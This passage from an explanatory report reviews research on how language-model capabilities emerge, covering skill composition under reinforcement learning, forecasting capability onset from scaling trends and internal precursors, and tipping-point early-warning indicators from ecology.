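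Llama might also have learned how to solve the puzzles from the correct solutions. To rule this out, the researchers prepared examples that showed all four habits but always ended in a wrong answer. Llama improved just as much after training on these as it had with correct solutions. Llama needed the examples to show it how to search for an answer, such as by noticing that a result was too high and trying something else. Reinforcement learning could then reward the searches that succeeded.

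The likely reason is that reinforcement learning can strengthen a habit only if the habit sometimes appears in successful attempts. In this experiment the model made 1,024 attempts per step, or 256,000 over 250 steps. A habit that appeared in one attempt out of 100 would occur about 2,560 times, giving training many chances to strengthen it. At one in 100,000, it would occur only two or three times, and those attempts might all fail. A small initial difference in how often a model checks its work can therefore lead to a large difference in what it learns.

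Some habits mattered more than others. When Llama had learned all four, reinforcement learning strengthened checking and backtracking but weakened the other two. All five main example sets included backtracking, so we can't tell from the experiment whether checking alone would have been enough. After training on examples with empty reasoning, Qwen stopped trying the habits and did worse, which is some evidence that the habits had helped it.

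Because the examples all came from Countdown, they might have taught Llama something specific to that game. Gandhi and colleagues therefore made two sets of more general mathematical text, each containing 8.3 million tokens. Both sets had the same format, but one was rich in the four habits and the other had few of them. During reinforcement learning, Llama again improved about as much as Qwen if it had first been trained on the rich set, but only a little if it had been trained on the other.

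This is good evidence that the habits made the later improvement reachable by this method. They were not strictly necessary, since Llama reached 30 per cent without them and might have gone further with longer training or a different method. The experiment also did not demonstrate a full cascade, because the researchers measured the final improvement only on Countdown. They did not show that the habits led to several different capabilities, or that success at Countdown led to anything else.

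### Joining known skills

A model that can combine its skills freely could gain a lot from each new one. With 25 skills, there are 625 ways to apply two in a row, counting repeats, and a 26th skill adds 51 more. But a model that has two skills can't necessarily use them together.

In *From f(x) and g(x) to f(g(x))*, Yuan, Chen and colleagues (2025) tested whether reinforcement learning can teach a model to combine skills. They first taught 25 functions to Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct. Each function changed a string of letters, for example by removing vowels or reversing the order, and had a meaningless name so that the model could not guess what it did. The researchers then trained copies of the model further in different ways and tested them on combinations of functions that had not appeared in that training.

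| Further training | Two functions in a row | Three functions in a row |
|---|---|---|
| Reinforcement learning on single functions | Below 25% | Near zero |
| Repeated training on the model's own correct solutions to pairs | 15% | At most 2.6% |
| Reinforcement learning on pairs | 64% | 27% |

More practice on single functions hardly helped the model combine them, even though it got about 90 per cent of the single-function problems right. Practice on pairs also helped with longer chains, raising accuracy on chains of four functions from 1 to 15 per cent.

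On chains of five functions, the lead of a model trained with reinforcement learning over the original model grew from 4 percentage points with one attempt at each problem to about 25 with 1,024. If reinforcement learning only made a model more reliable at things it could already do occasionally, as some researchers argue, the original model should have caught up with more attempts. *RL Post-Training Builds Compositional Reasoning Strategies* reports a similar result in an artificial language of symbols, where the trained model solved problems that the original model rarely solved even with far more attempts.

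Yuan and colleagues also tested whether the ability to combine string functions would help with Countdown. A model that had learned the basic skills of Countdown solved about 17 per cent of three-number puzzles. Reinforcement learning on single string functions raised this to about 20 per cent, and training that included pairs of functions raised it to 35 per cent. A model that could combine string functions but had not learned the basics of Countdown failed completely. In this experiment, the basic skills were a prerequisite, and practice at combining functions made them much more useful.

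A model may need examples of combined skills before reinforcement learning can help it combine more of them. *Select and Improve* (2026) tested models that had learned separate types of arithmetic problem, using reinforcement learning to train them on chains of three to five such problems. This helped only if earlier training had included some two-part chains, a result the paper describes as "in tension" with Yuan's.

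The difficulty of the practice problems may explain the difference. Yuan's model practised on pairs, which it could sometimes solve, so reinforcement learning had successes to reward. A model that starts with long chains may almost never succeed. *Compositional Self-Improvement* (2026) supports this explanation. On chains of four string functions, reinforcement learning alone left accuracy below 3 per cent, even with twice the training budget. After a warm-up on worked examples of combined functions, accuracy was about 40 per cent, and reinforcement learning raised it to about 50. As with Llama's reasoning habits, a modest starting ability made the later training effective.

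In *Compositional Reasoning in Language Models under Reinforcement Learning Post-Training*, He, Li and colleagues (2026) studied the problem with tasks closer to ordinary programming. They trained models to make either one change to a data structure, such as inserting a number into a list, or a series of changes. Training on single changes did not reliably help with a series, but training on a series usually also helped with single changes. They saw this in models from three families, with four to eight billion parameters.

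The difference was greatest when a task split into branches whose results the model later had to merge. Every version of the model handled single steps almost perfectly, but the accuracy of the one trained only on single steps soon fell to near zero as full tasks grew longer. Training on full tasks helped a good deal, though accuracy still dropped sharply with length. This training brought only modest gains on tasks that required skills the model had not practised.

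He and colleagues give a mathematical reason why good performance on single steps may not carry over. If ε is the average error rate in single-step practice, then under their assumptions

chance of failing the whole task ≤ C × ε

where C measures how poorly the practice problems cover the situations that arise in the whole task. For each situation, they divide the expected number of times it arises in a task by its share of the practice problems, and C is the largest result. Suppose every full task includes one awkward situation that makes up only one in 1,000 practice problems. C is then at least 1,000. A model could have an average error rate of just 0.1 per cent in practice and still fail every full task, if all its errors fell on that situation. When a situation never occurs in practice, the single-step score gives no guarantee at all.

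Results also vary with the subject. *OMEGA* (2025) found that models that had mastered two mathematical skills separately usually failed when a problem required both. *RL Grokking Recipe* (2025) found that programming skills combined more readily, perhaps because a program can often join two existing pieces without a new idea. But its models still scored near zero on problems that needed a new kind of solution. So the ability to combine skills might make many combinations reachable at once, but it doesn't seem to produce the new ideas that some problems require.

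In 2024, Lubana and colleagues proposed a theory of why many combined abilities might appear together. It draws on percolation, the mathematics of how scattered links suddenly join into a large network. For example, a model might learn about 900 objects and 400 properties from training examples that each link one object to one property. Random links form only small clusters until they number about 600, the square root of 900 × 400. Beyond that point, one large cluster begins to connect many of the objects and properties, although the model has seen only a tiny fraction of the 360,000 possible pairs. If the model can generalise within a connected cluster, it may start to handle many unfamiliar combinations at about the same time.

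In that case the new abilities would share a cause, without any one of them making the others reachable. A supply experiment could distinguish this from a cascade. If teaching a model one of the combinations did little to improve the others, percolation would explain the sudden group of gains better than a cascade would.

### What the experiments have not reached

Most of the models in these experiments had eight billion parameters or fewer, and most of the tasks were puzzles, artificial languages or simple programming exercises. Each study tested one or two dependencies. None tested whether one capability made a second reachable and the second then made a third reachable, so cascades of several steps remain untested even in small models.

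None of these studies changed the training of a frontier model. A proper experiment would require training at least two versions, one with the suspected prerequisite and one without, and probably repeating each to account for chance. An outside evaluator can remove a tool from a finished agent or teach a new habit to a model whose weights are public. These tests help show what a model relies on and what it can learn next, but they can't show whether a frontier model would have gained the later capability without the earlier one.

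## Forecasting when a capability will appear

If we know that one capability depends on another, we can predict which will appear first, but not when either will appear. Researchers have tried to forecast the timing before training, by using smaller models to predict what a larger one will be able to do, and during training, by examining the unfinished model to tell whether a capability is about to appear.

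Training loss is easy to forecast, but it can fall for a long time before the score on a particular task starts to rise. To predict when the score will rise, a forecaster needs a measurement that changes while the score is still flat.

### From smaller models to larger ones

One way to get such a measurement is to give small models far more attempts. Hu, Liu and colleagues (2023), in *Predicting Emergent Abilities with Infinite Resolution Evaluation*, let models answer each question up to 100,000 times. Their method, PassUntil, samples answers until one or two are correct, then divides the number of correct answers by the number of attempts. If a model first gets a question right on its 20,000th attempt, its estimated success rate is 0.005 per cent, whereas an ordinary test would record zero.

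The success rate on a whole answer should rise with model size along the same kind of curve that Schaeffer used for a single token:

success = exp(−cN^−α)

where N is the number of parameters and c and α are positive constants. Suppose a small model succeeds once in 100,000 attempts and a model ten times larger succeeds once in 1,000. As powers of ten, these rates are 10⁻⁵ and 10⁻³. Under the formula, every tenfold increase in size multiplies the exponent by the same factor, which here is 0.6. The next three models should therefore succeed about 1.6, 8 and 22 per cent of the time.

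Hu and colleagues trained two series of models ranging from 30 million to 2.4 billion parameters. They fitted the formula to the models with up to 1.5 billion parameters and used it to forecast the largest model's performance. The forecasts were best when they fitted each question separately and, for the hardest questions, also used the loss on the correct answer.

| Test | Forecast success rate | Actual success rate |
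|---|---|---|
| Writing short programs, first series | 5.99% | 5.99% |
| Writing short programs, second series | 4.40% | 4.28% |
| Working out dates | 0.352% | 0.346% |
| Naming films from emoji | 0.311% | 0.261% |

The forecast for the films was 19 per cent too high, which is still useful on a test where small models appear to fail completely. However, the largest model was only 1.6 times the size of the next largest. It also failed at least 94 per cent of the time on every test, so the experiment did not include models large enough to succeed often.

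The method also doesn't work on multiple-choice tests, because correct guesses hide the small improvements. Some abilities improve faster than the formula allows. On five of eight tasks with deliberately odd patterns, such as unusual ways of writing dates, improvement sped up as the models grew. The other three tasks lacked measurements for the smallest models, which failed all 100,000 attempts. Hu and colleagues could fit curves to the five tasks afterwards but did not forecast them.

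They showed that a need for several reasoning steps cannot explain this acceleration, because the hardest step eventually limits progress on the whole task. They suggest that a model may have two methods for the same task. The method that improves faster starts out worse, so it has no visible effect until it overtakes the other. A forecaster who extrapolates from early results will then expect the ability later than it appears. Gaining a prerequisite could have the same effect by making a better method available, and extrapolation would then fail just when a cascade begins.

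Very low success rates can also matter in themselves, because a behaviour that occurs once in a million answers will occur often in a widely used product. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (Barez, Wu and colleagues, 2026), a survey of research on the internal workings of models, describes a method for estimating such risks. The method uses the highest probabilities of harmful behaviour in a small sample of queries to forecast the risk across up to 1,000 times as many queries.

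Fine-tuning offers another way to see a jump early. Snell, Wallace and colleagues (2024), in *Predicting Emergent Capabilities by Finetuning*, found that a model fine-tuned on a task starts to beat chance at an earlier stage of its initial training than a model that sees only a few examples in its prompt. More fine-tuning examples move the starting point earlier still. They described each model's score as

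score = B + A × max(E − L, 0)

where L is the model's training loss, B is the score from guessing, A is the rate of improvement, and E is the loss at which improvement starts. They measured how E moves as the number of fine-tuning examples changes, then followed that trend back to the handful of examples in a prompt. The result is a forecast of the loss at which an ordinary model will begin to succeed.

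To test this, the researchers fitted the trend to saved copies of a model with 3 billion parameters and checked it against models with 7 billion and 13 billion. On all four benchmarks, the forecast was within 0.1 of the true value of E. They then removed the strongest saved copies to see how far ahead they could forecast. For exam questions and mathematical word problems, the earliest successful forecasts came from models trained with about a quarter of the compute needed for the jump. For common sense and grammar, the figure was about half. On the word problems, one failed forecast fell between two successful ones, so a forecaster could not have relied on the method that far ahead.

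Snell and colleagues also tried a harder case, a programming benchmark called APPS. The largest Llama 2 model, with 70 billion parameters, solved only 0.16 per cent of its problems. They forecast that models trained on the same data would begin to succeed at about 325 billion parameters, with a likely range of 250 to 500 billion. They could not check this, because no such model exists. The forecast put E only 0.15 below the loss of the 70-billion model, yet reaching it would take more than four times as many parameters. An error of 0.1 in the loss, which counted as a success in the main tests, could therefore mean a large error in the forecast number of parameters for a model of that size.

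An ability is easier to forecast once some models show a little of it. OpenAI forecast some of GPT-4's scores from models trained with a thousandth of its compute, but those models had already begun to improve on the tasks. *Observational Scaling Laws and the Predictability of Language Model Performance* (Ruan, Maddison and Hashimoto, 2024) also relies on early improvement, but it avoids the cost of training models by using ones that others have released.

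Ruan and colleagues collected the scores of 77 models from 21 families on eight common benchmarks. Three combined scores captured about 97 per cent of the differences between models, and one general score captured nearly 80 per cent. Within a family, the general score rose in proportion to the logarithm of training compute, though some families gained more from the same compute than others. The researchers then fitted an S-shaped curve that links the combined scores to success on a harder task.

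"Observational Scaling Laws and the Predictability of Language Model Performance" fitted curves to the results of weaker models and used them to forecast the results of stronger ones. On tasks that earlier researchers had called emergent, such as unscrambling words and three-digit subtraction, these forecasts were much more accurate than forecasts from compute alone. The method also forecast GPT-4's performance as an agent well, although that test had only one or two strong models to check against. In May 2024 the researchers published their formulas and promised to score the forecasts four months later. By September they had 20 new models to test, including Llama 3.1 with 405 billion parameters, and the forecasts for the emergent tasks held up well.

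Publishing the formulas in advance makes this stronger evidence than a curve fitted after the results are known. But the method requires the new model's scores on ordinary benchmarks. If the model hasn't been trained yet, a forecaster must first estimate those scores from compute, which adds another source of error.

### How often the trends fail

Successful forecasts can make capabilities look more predictable than they are if researchers choose tasks that improve smoothly. In *Scaling Laws Are Unreliable for Downstream Tasks*, Lourie, Hu and Cho (2025) re-examined 46 tasks from an earlier study and found that only 18 (39 per cent) followed a simple trend as the loss fell. On the other 28, scores either fell as models improved, rose before falling, varied too much to show a pattern, showed no trend, or jumped.

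A trend found in one experiment did not always appear in another. Scores on CommonsenseQA, a multiple-choice test of everyday knowledge, rose and fell in one group of models but improved smoothly in a second group. The two experiments differed in details such as the number of answer choices. On another test, one group showed no trend only because its models' losses were too similar to reveal one. Changing the text used to measure loss could even reverse which training data appeared better for a task.

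The figure of 39 per cent applies to one set of tasks and one simple family of curves. Some of the remaining 61 per cent may still be predictable, since an S-shaped curve or a larger number of attempts might reveal a pattern. But the figure does mean that a forecaster should show that a trend exists for a given task before extrapolating it.

Some trends may break because of how researchers trained the small models. Lourie, Cho and colleagues (2026), in *Small-Scale Experiments*, studied models with 4 to 268 million parameters and varied settings such as the learning rate, which controls how much each training step changes the model. With only four combinations of settings at each size, the usual smooth fall in loss was not visible. With 64 it was clear, and with 256 it was accurate enough to extrapolate. Small models are especially sensitive to these settings. About 8 per cent of random combinations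 came close to the best result at 4 million parameters, compared with 28 per cent at 134 million. A badly tuned small model can therefore look much further from a capability than it is, which would make the larger model's success seem like a jump.

The most recent large test of such forecasts is *Prescriptive Scaling Reveals the Evolution of Language Model Capabilities* (Zhang, Jin and colleagues, 2026), which covers models from 2022 to 2026. It used results from about 7,000 versions of models to estimate the score that the best models reach with a given amount of compute. It fitted these limits to earlier generations and checked them on later ones. On four of six benchmarks, the share of later models that stayed within the limit was within 2 per cent of the intended share. In mathematics, however, the limit for a given amount of compute kept rising, which better training after the initial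 stage would explain. New methods can therefore make a forecast based on compute out of date, even if it correctly describes the models it was based on.

### Within one training run

A forecaster who watches a single model during training knows the training settings from the start. They can also look inside copies of the model saved along the way for a precursor, a measurable change that comes before the capability and helps predict when it will appear.

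The training settings alone can be surprisingly informative. Aoyama, Wilcox and Schneider (2025), in *Predicting the Emergence of Induction Heads in Language Model Pretraining*, studied when models form induction heads, the parts that copy a repeated pattern. They found that

number of updates = e^13.26 / (B^0.37 × C^0.62)

where an update is one adjustment of the model's weights, B is the number of text sequences in each update and C is the length of each sequence in tokens. With 16 sequences of 1,024 tokens, the heads should begin to form after about 2,800 updates, or 46 million tokens. With 512 sequences of the same length, they should form after about 780 updates, but the model will have read some 400 million tokens by then.

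Predicted and observed times had a correlation of 0.986 across models with 50 million to seven billion parameters, and model size made no significant difference. The constants came from finished runs, so this figure measures how well the equation describes known results rather than the accuracy of forecasts made in advance. Aoyama and colleagues also found that the heads never formed with sequences of 16 tokens or fewer. In artificial text, the heads formed only if pairs of tokens recurred often enough and the second token followed the first reliably enough. Reliability mattered more than twice as much as frequency.

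An equation of this kind gives the same date for every run with the same settings, so a forecaster needs a signal from the run itself to explain why a capability appears earlier in one run than in another. Notsawo, Zhou and colleagues (2023), in *Predicting Grokking Long Before it Happens*, looked for such a signal in small models learning arithmetic. In grokking, a model memorises its training examples quickly but learns to solve new ones only much later, if at all. One of their models memorised its examples within 300 steps but needed about 7,000 to solve new ones.

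The researchers compared how strongly the training loss oscillated in the first 400 steps with the model's accuracy on new problems at step 10,000. Across many combinations of settings, the pattern of early oscillation resembled the pattern of later success. Early oscillation may therefore help predict whether grokking will happen, but not when. High learning rates also increased oscillation without leading to grokking, and the researchers did not report how often a warning based on oscillation would be false.

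In *Loss Landscape Degeneracy Drives Stagewise Development in Transformers*, Hoogland, Wang and colleagues (2024) tracked an internal measure, the local learning coefficient. Roughly, it is lower when there are more ways to adjust a model's weights slightly without making its predictions worse. In a language model with three million parameters, the coefficient rose and fell during training, with short plateaus that the researchers used to divide training into five stages. The model first learned which tokens tend to follow which, and then common longer phrases. In the next two stages it formed previous-token heads and then the induction heads that rely on them.

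This is good evidence that the model developed in a definite order, but it is not yet a forecast, because Hoogland and colleagues found the pauses by smoothing the curve after training had finished. Someone watching the run live would not know whether a pause marked the end of a stage until the curve moved again. Barez and colleagues find the same weakness in nearly all research on internal precursors. Researchers usually study the finished model, work out which internal change mattered, and then trace it back through saved copies. Because they start with a model that already has the capability, they never find out how often the same change occurs without the capability following.

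### Thirty runs that differed only in their seed

*Capability Emergence Can Be Forecast* (Howe, 2026) is the most careful attempt at this problem. Howe tried to forecast the training step at which small transformers would learn to copy a repeated sequence. He trained 30 two-layer models on an artificial language, and the runs differed only in their random seeds.

Howe defined this event in advance as an advantage of at least 2 nats on repeated random sequences at two checks in a row. An advantage of 2 nats means that the model gives the right token about seven times as much probability as it would without the repetition. The precursor was the previous-token head, which Howe tracked by measuring how strongly any head in the first layer attended to the preceding token, on a scale from 0 to 1. Howe set the alarm to trigger when this measure reached 0.10.

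Copying appeared between steps 5,650 and 7,400. When the precursor appeared earlier in a run, copying almost always did too, with a rank correlation of 0.977 (1 would mean exactly the same order). The precursor appeared a median of 975 steps before copying, or about 15 per cent of the steps taken before copying appeared.

For comparison, Howe tried the training loss, with the alarm level that worked best in hindsight. The loss ordered the runs equally well, again with a correlation of 0.977, but its median lead was only 50 steps, and in at least one run the alarm came 25 steps too late. The loss was detecting copying as it emerged. The models' first weak signs of copying didn't predict the arrival time either, with a correlation of −0.03.

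Howe also tested the precursor alarm on 15 models that would never learn to copy. Ten were trained on the same language with all repetition removed, so they had nothing to copy. The other five had only one layer, which makes an ordinary induction head impossible. The alarm did not go off for any of them. Howe had expected the previous-token head to form even without repetition and cause false alarms, but in this language the head was useful only for copying.

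The forecast was an interval from 825 to 1,125 steps after the alarm. Howe set its width using half of the runs, checked it on the other half, and then applied the rule unchanged to two new groups of models.

| Test | Arrivals inside the interval | False alarms | Median lead |
|---|---|---|---|
| Same settings, other seeds | 15 of 15 | 0 of 15 | 975 steps |
| Wider model, less repetition | 10 of 10 | 0 of 3 | 1,012 steps |
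| New artificial language | 9 of 10 | 0 of 3 | 988 steps |

The fair baseline is a forecast that ignores the precursor. For the first group, always predicting step 6,525 would never have been wrong by more than 875 steps, because the runs were so alike. The precursor narrowed the range from 1,750 steps to 300, which is a real improvement, though Howe's test would be more demanding if arrival times varied more.

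### Where the precursor failed

Howe then designed a language to make the rule fail. Each token depended on the previous two tokens, rather than only the previous one as in the first language. This made previous-token heads useful for ordinary prediction, even if a model never learned to copy.

In ten runs where copying could not develop, the alarm still went off every time, between steps 650 and 4,400. The precursor correctly showed that a part was in place, but the model was using that part for something else. Any precursor can fail this way if it is useful for more than one thing. For example, an agent might learn to keep notes because they help with long conversations, and an evaluator might mistake this for a sign that it will soon manage large projects.

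To avoid false alarms, Howe required two signals at the same check, the previous-token head and the first weak signs of copying. Weak copying alone had also caused false alarms in two of ten runs, but the two signals together caused none in the ten blocked runs. In ten runs where copying did arrive, they predicted the exact order of arrival, with a median lead of 1,900 steps. Howe settled on this rule before testing it in the new language. The combination probably works better because the head shows that a necessary part exists, and weak copying shows that the model has begun to use it.

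The interval of about 975 steps also failed when training went at a different pace. Halving the learning rate made the gap between precursor and copying 2.27 times as long, and halving the number of sequences per update made it 2.35 times as long. Looking back over 80 runs, Howe found that the alarm came at a fairly constant fraction of the time to arrival, with a median of 0.843. This gives a new rule:

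arrival time ≈ 1.19 × alarm time

Across the 80 runs, the fraction ranged from 0.739 to 0.898, so Howe set a forecast interval of 1.11 to 1.36 times the alarm time. In a fresh test at a new learning rate, all five arrivals fell within that interval.

The new rule works under more conditions but is much less precise. An alarm at step 5,000 now gives a forecast of 5,550 to 6,800, an interval of 1,250 steps instead of 300. Howe chose the interval to include every earlier run, so five successes in a row was a fairly easy test to pass. Nobody knows why the fraction is close to 0.84, or whether it would be the same for another capability.

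Public models support the order of events but provide little evidence about timing. In five sets of checkpoints from the Pythia family and two from the OLMo family, the precursor appeared before copying. At about one billion training tokens, an OLMo-2 model had the precursor but could not copy. Copying first appeared in the checkpoint at 21 billion tokens, so the gap could have been almost any length up to 20 billion tokens. All five Pythia models shared the relevant settings and began to copy at the same point, as expected from Aoyama's equation. They therefore could not show whether the precursor explains differences between runs.

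Howe had less success forecasting grokking in 466 earlier training runs. One forecaster gave a median warning of 10,400 steps under ordinary conditions but none when Howe changed the training method, because the change disturbed the features it relied on. In one set of arithmetic tasks, no rule could keep false alarms to 5 per cent, since some models that never succeeded showed more apparent progress than successful models did before their jump. Another signal seemed to give 34,200 steps of warning but failed on new runs, because it had mostly been detecting Howe's changes to the training method.

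All the successful forecasts concern one capability in artificial languages, and Howe forecast its arrival time only in two-layer models. Researchers already knew a great deal about how this capability works. Howe recorded the predictions and rules publicly before each test, though in a personal repository and not with an independent body. The results show that a useful forecast is possible when the precursor is well understood, but they don't establish how much lead time a forecast would give for a frontier model.

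### How to score a forecast

The same procedure applies to any claimed early warning, whether it comes from inside a model, from a benchmark or from a panel of experts.

The forecaster should first define the event so that two people would agree on whether it has happened. A fixed standard works best, such as solving at least 50 per cent of new problems at two checks in a row. Howe twice defined arrival as reaching half of a run's own highest score, and both times an unusual result distorted the definition. That standard also can't be used during training, because nobody knows the highest score until the run ends.

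A report on a forecasting signal should give both its accuracy and its lead time. Howe's original plan compared signals only by how well they ranked the runs, which would have made the loss look as good as the precursor. An alarm after the event should count as having no lead time, and an event with no alarm before it should count as a miss. If the forecast is an interval, the report should give its width as well as the share of arrivals that fell inside it, since a very wide interval is almost always right.

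Neither measure is enough without cases in which the capability never appears. An alarm that sounded on the first day of every project would never miss an event and would give the longest possible warning, but we could see the problem from its false-alarm rate. Developers can create cases without the capability by removing the training data it needs, or by changing a model's design so that it cannot form. Some of these cases should include the precursor for an unrelated reason, as Howe's second language did. A run that ended early is a poor example, because the capability might have appeared later and the alarm might have been correct.

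Howe reports no false alarms from the combined signal in 33 blocked runs. With so few runs, the true false-alarm rate could still be as high as about 9 per cent by the rule of three (3/n), even for runs of the same kinds. Good evidence that the rate is below 5 per cent would require about 60 such runs without a false alarm.

The forecaster should then fix the signal, the alarm level, the definition of the event and the width of the interval before testing. The test should use new runs or new models and score them once. Adjusting the alarm level after seeing the results turns the test into more practice data. It also helps to score a simple baseline, such as a constant date or a threshold on the loss, on the same cases, because a complicated signal is worth having only if it does better.

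Finally, the rule must be tested again whenever training changes in a way that might affect it. This is a serious problem for frontier developers, who usually train one large model at a time and seldom repeat a run. They could calibrate a rule on many small models, including ones built to lack the capability, and publish its forecast for the next large one. Each large model would then add one test per capability, so a reliable record would take years to build.

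Forecasting a whole cascade would be harder still, because the uncertainty grows with each capability in the chain. Suppose the arrival of one capability served as the alarm for a second, and Howe's interval of 1.11 to 1.36 applied to both forecasts. Nobody has tested these assumptions, but under them an alarm at step 5,000 would put the first capability between steps 5,550 and 6,800, and the second between about 6,200 and 9,200. An evaluator would do better to issue a new forecast for the second capability once the first has arrived. For most capabilities that worry evaluators, even the first forecast is not yet possible, because no one has identified a precursor.

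## Tipping-point indicators from ecology and climate science

Ecologists and climate scientists often have to forecast a sudden change without understanding its mechanism well enough to look for a specific precursor. Many measure how quickly a system recovers from small disturbances, because recovery should slow before some kinds of sudden change. If this also held for AI, an evaluator could get a warning about a capability that nobody had thought to look for.

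### A ball in a flattening valley

A tipping point is the level of some outside pressure at which a system loses its stable state and moves to a different one. For example, a shallow lake can be clear, with plants growing on the bottom, or murky with algae. Fertiliser from nearby farms pushes it towards the murky state. The water may look much the same for years, until a little more fertiliser turns it murky. Clearing it again usually means cutting the fertiliser well below the level at which the lake turned.

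Critical slowing down means that a system recovers more and more slowly from small disturbances as it nears a tipping point. A lake, for example, is like a ball resting at the bottom of a valley. Storms and warm spells push the ball up the slope, and it rolls back. More fertiliser makes the valley shallower, so the ball takes longer to return after each push. Once the valley is flat, the ball rolls away into the next one.

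In *Early-warning signals for critical transitions* (2009), Scheffer, Bascompte and colleagues argued that the same warning signs should appear in lakes, climates, brains and markets, because very different systems behave alike near a tipping point. The most direct test is to disturb a system slightly and time its recovery. This is impractical for most natural systems, so they proposed using disturbances that occur anyway.

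### Two indicators from one equation

Let x(t) be a system's distance from its resting state at time t. The simplest model of recovery is

x(t+1) = a·x(t) + noise

where a is the share of a disturbance that remains after one time step, and the noise is a new random push at every step.

The lag-1 autocorrelation is the correlation between each measurement and the next. Multiplying both sides by *x*(*t*) and averaging leaves *a* times the variance of *x*, because the new noise is unrelated to *x*(*t*) and its term averages to zero. Dividing by that variance shows that the lag-1 autocorrelation is *a*.

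The variance, V, follows from the same equation. If the system's general behaviour is steady, V is the same at every step, so V = a²V + s², where s² is the variance of the noise. Rearranging gives

V = s² / (1 − a²)

| Share of a disturbance left after one step (a) | Steps until half of it is gone | Variance, as a multiple of the noise variance |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 1 | 1.3 |
| 0.9 | 6.6 | 5.3 |
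| 0.99 | 69 | 50 |

As a system nears its tipping point, *a* approaches 1, and autocorrelation and variance both rise. When Scheffer and colleagues raised the harvest rate from 1 to 2.6 in a simulated population of fish or other animals, the autocorrelation rose from 0.76 to 0.90 and the standard deviation (the square root of the variance) rose from 0.016 to 0.091.

The multiplication number, k, plays the same role in a cascade of gains as a does here. As k approaches 1, the effects of one extra gain fade more slowly. Fermi's pile took so long to settle just below the critical point for the same reason.

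Variance also rises when disturbances get bigger, even if recovery hasn't slowed. In the simple model, bigger disturbances don't change autocorrelation, but random measurement errors lower it. A rise in both is therefore better evidence of slowing recovery than a rise in only one.

### Measuring the indicators in a real record

Alvarez-Martinez and Miramontes (2026), in *Early Warning Signals in Ecological Time-Series*, review how ecologists apply these formulas. The usual procedure has five steps.

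1. Remove the trend and any seasonal cycle. A steady rise makes each value resemble the one before it, even in a system that recovers immediately.
2. Choose a window of at least 30 to 50 measurements, often half the record, and slide it forward through time.
3. Calculate the variance and the lag-1 autocorrelation in each window.
4. Measure whether they rise, usually with Kendall's tau. This compares every pair of windows and subtracts the share in which the later value is lower from the share in which it is higher. If the later value is higher in 80 per cent of pairs and lower in 20 per cent, tau is 0.6.
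5. Repeat the calculation on surrogate data, which are artificial records with the same overall autocorrelation but no approaching tipping point. If 200 of 1,000 surrogates have a tau at least as high as the real record, the rise is unremarkable.

Surrogate data are needed because neighbouring windows share most of their measurements. An indicator therefore changes smoothly and can rise for a long time by chance, so ordinary significance tests give too many false positives. The estimate from any single window is also imprecise. With 50 measurements and a true autocorrelation of 0.5, the typical error is about 0.12, so a rise to 0.6 would be hard to detect.

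The result can also depend on the window length and how strongly the analyst smooths the data. The analyst should try several reasonable choices of each and report all the results, since reporting only the most striking one would defeat the purpose of the surrogates.

### How the indicators have performed

Scheffer and colleagues cited an analysis of eight abrupt ancient climate changes, including the one that covered Antarctica in ice about 34 million years ago. Autocorrelation had risen before all eight. *Learning from the past*, a later paper by Ma, Zeng and colleagues (2024), found weaker support across twelve transitions, including losses of oxygen in the Mediterranean, the ends of ice ages and upheavals in ancient Pueblo societies. Variance rose before nine of them and autocorrelation before seven.

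Counts like these leave out false alarms. *Lack of Critical Slowing Down* reports that variability in financial markets rose before every known crash in its data, but also seven times when no crash followed. The crashes did not show critical slowing down, so the rise in variability had some other cause.

Studying only systems that are known to have tipped can also mislead researchers. *Early Warning Signals and the Prosecutor's Fallacy* (Boettiger and Hastings, 2012) simulated animal populations under conditions that never changed. No tipping point was approaching, but 266 of 1,000 populations died out by chance. Variance and autocorrelation had often risen strongly before those collapses.

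A healthy population dies out by chance only if several losses happen in quick succession. That run of losses makes neighbouring measurements more similar and spreads the values out, just as slowing down would. Choosing records because they end in collapse therefore selects the ones most likely to contain a false signal. The eight climate changes were chosen this way, so the perfect score is less impressive.

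Experiments avoid this problem if researchers decide in advance which systems to disturb and also monitor undisturbed ones. *Early Warnings of Regime Shifts* (2011) describes an experiment in which researchers gradually added predatory fish to a lake over three years and monitored the lake next to it for comparison. Warning signs appeared in the altered lake more than a year before its food web had finished changing. This is good evidence that warning signs can occur in nature, though it comes from one pair of lakes.

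A recent test on honeybees gave worse results. *Critical slowing down in hive temperature does not provide actionable early warnings* (Proverbio, Weinans and colleagues, 2026) compared five hives that collapsed after a mite infestation with five treated hives that survived, using temperatures that sensors recorded inside the hives every 20 minutes. The researchers scored each indicator by its AUC, the chance that it gives a stronger warning for a randomly chosen collapsing hive than for a surviving one, so random guessing would score 0.5.

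| Warning sign | AUC from daily averages | AUC from readings every 20 minutes |
|---|---|---|
| Rising variance | 0.32 | 0.53 |
| Rising autocorrelation | 0.48 | 0.38 |
| Falling average temperature | 0.57 | 0.66 |

Variance and autocorrelation often rose in the collapsing hives, as the theory predicts, but they also rose in the healthy ones. The plain average was a better indicator than either, though still not a reliable one. Ten hives are too few for a precise comparison.

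Proverbio and colleagues also simulated a colony that really was approaching a tipping point. A year of data gave no lasting signal, however often they sampled it. With much longer records and frequent sampling, a signal became detectable after about 1,600 days, far too late to help a beekeeper. They recommend asking separately whether to expect slowing down, whether the available data could reveal it, and whether it would distinguish systems that will tip from those that won't.

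### Detectors that learn the signs

A neural network might pick up patterns that variance and autocorrelation miss. In *Deep learning for early warning signals of tipping points*, Bury, Sujith and colleagues (2021) trained one on hundreds of thousands of simulated records from randomly generated equations. Some records led up to one of three kinds of tipping point, and the rest led to none. On new simulations of the same sort, the network's F1 score was 84 to 88 per cent. F1 combines the share of alarms that are correct with the share of events they catch.

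Bury and colleagues then tested the network on 268 records from systems that were not in its training data, including models of animal populations and disease, Mediterranean sediments, ancient climates and a heated tube that begins to hum. It clearly beat both simple indicators in six of eight comparisons. It did about as well as autocorrelation on ancient climates, and in one disease comparison all three methods performed close to chance.

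These results are encouraging, but earlier researchers had already reported slowing down in the real systems used. In addition, the cases without a transition for the climate and sediment records were artificial series made with a simple equation like the one above. Real periods without a transition may be harder to tell apart from periods that lead up to one.

In *Neural models for prediction of spatially patterned phase transitions*, Dylewsky, Kéfi and colleagues (2025) tested how well such detectors transfer between three simulated systems that change in space as well as time. One system models dryland vegetation, and the other two are physics models. Detectors were nearly perfect on the system they were trained on, but on another system some did almost as well and others did no better than chance. A detector trained on vegetation worked much better on one of the physics models than a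 detector trained on that physics model did on vegetation. An evaluator therefore can't assume that a detector trained on small AI models will work on a frontier model, even if one trained on a frontier model works on small models.

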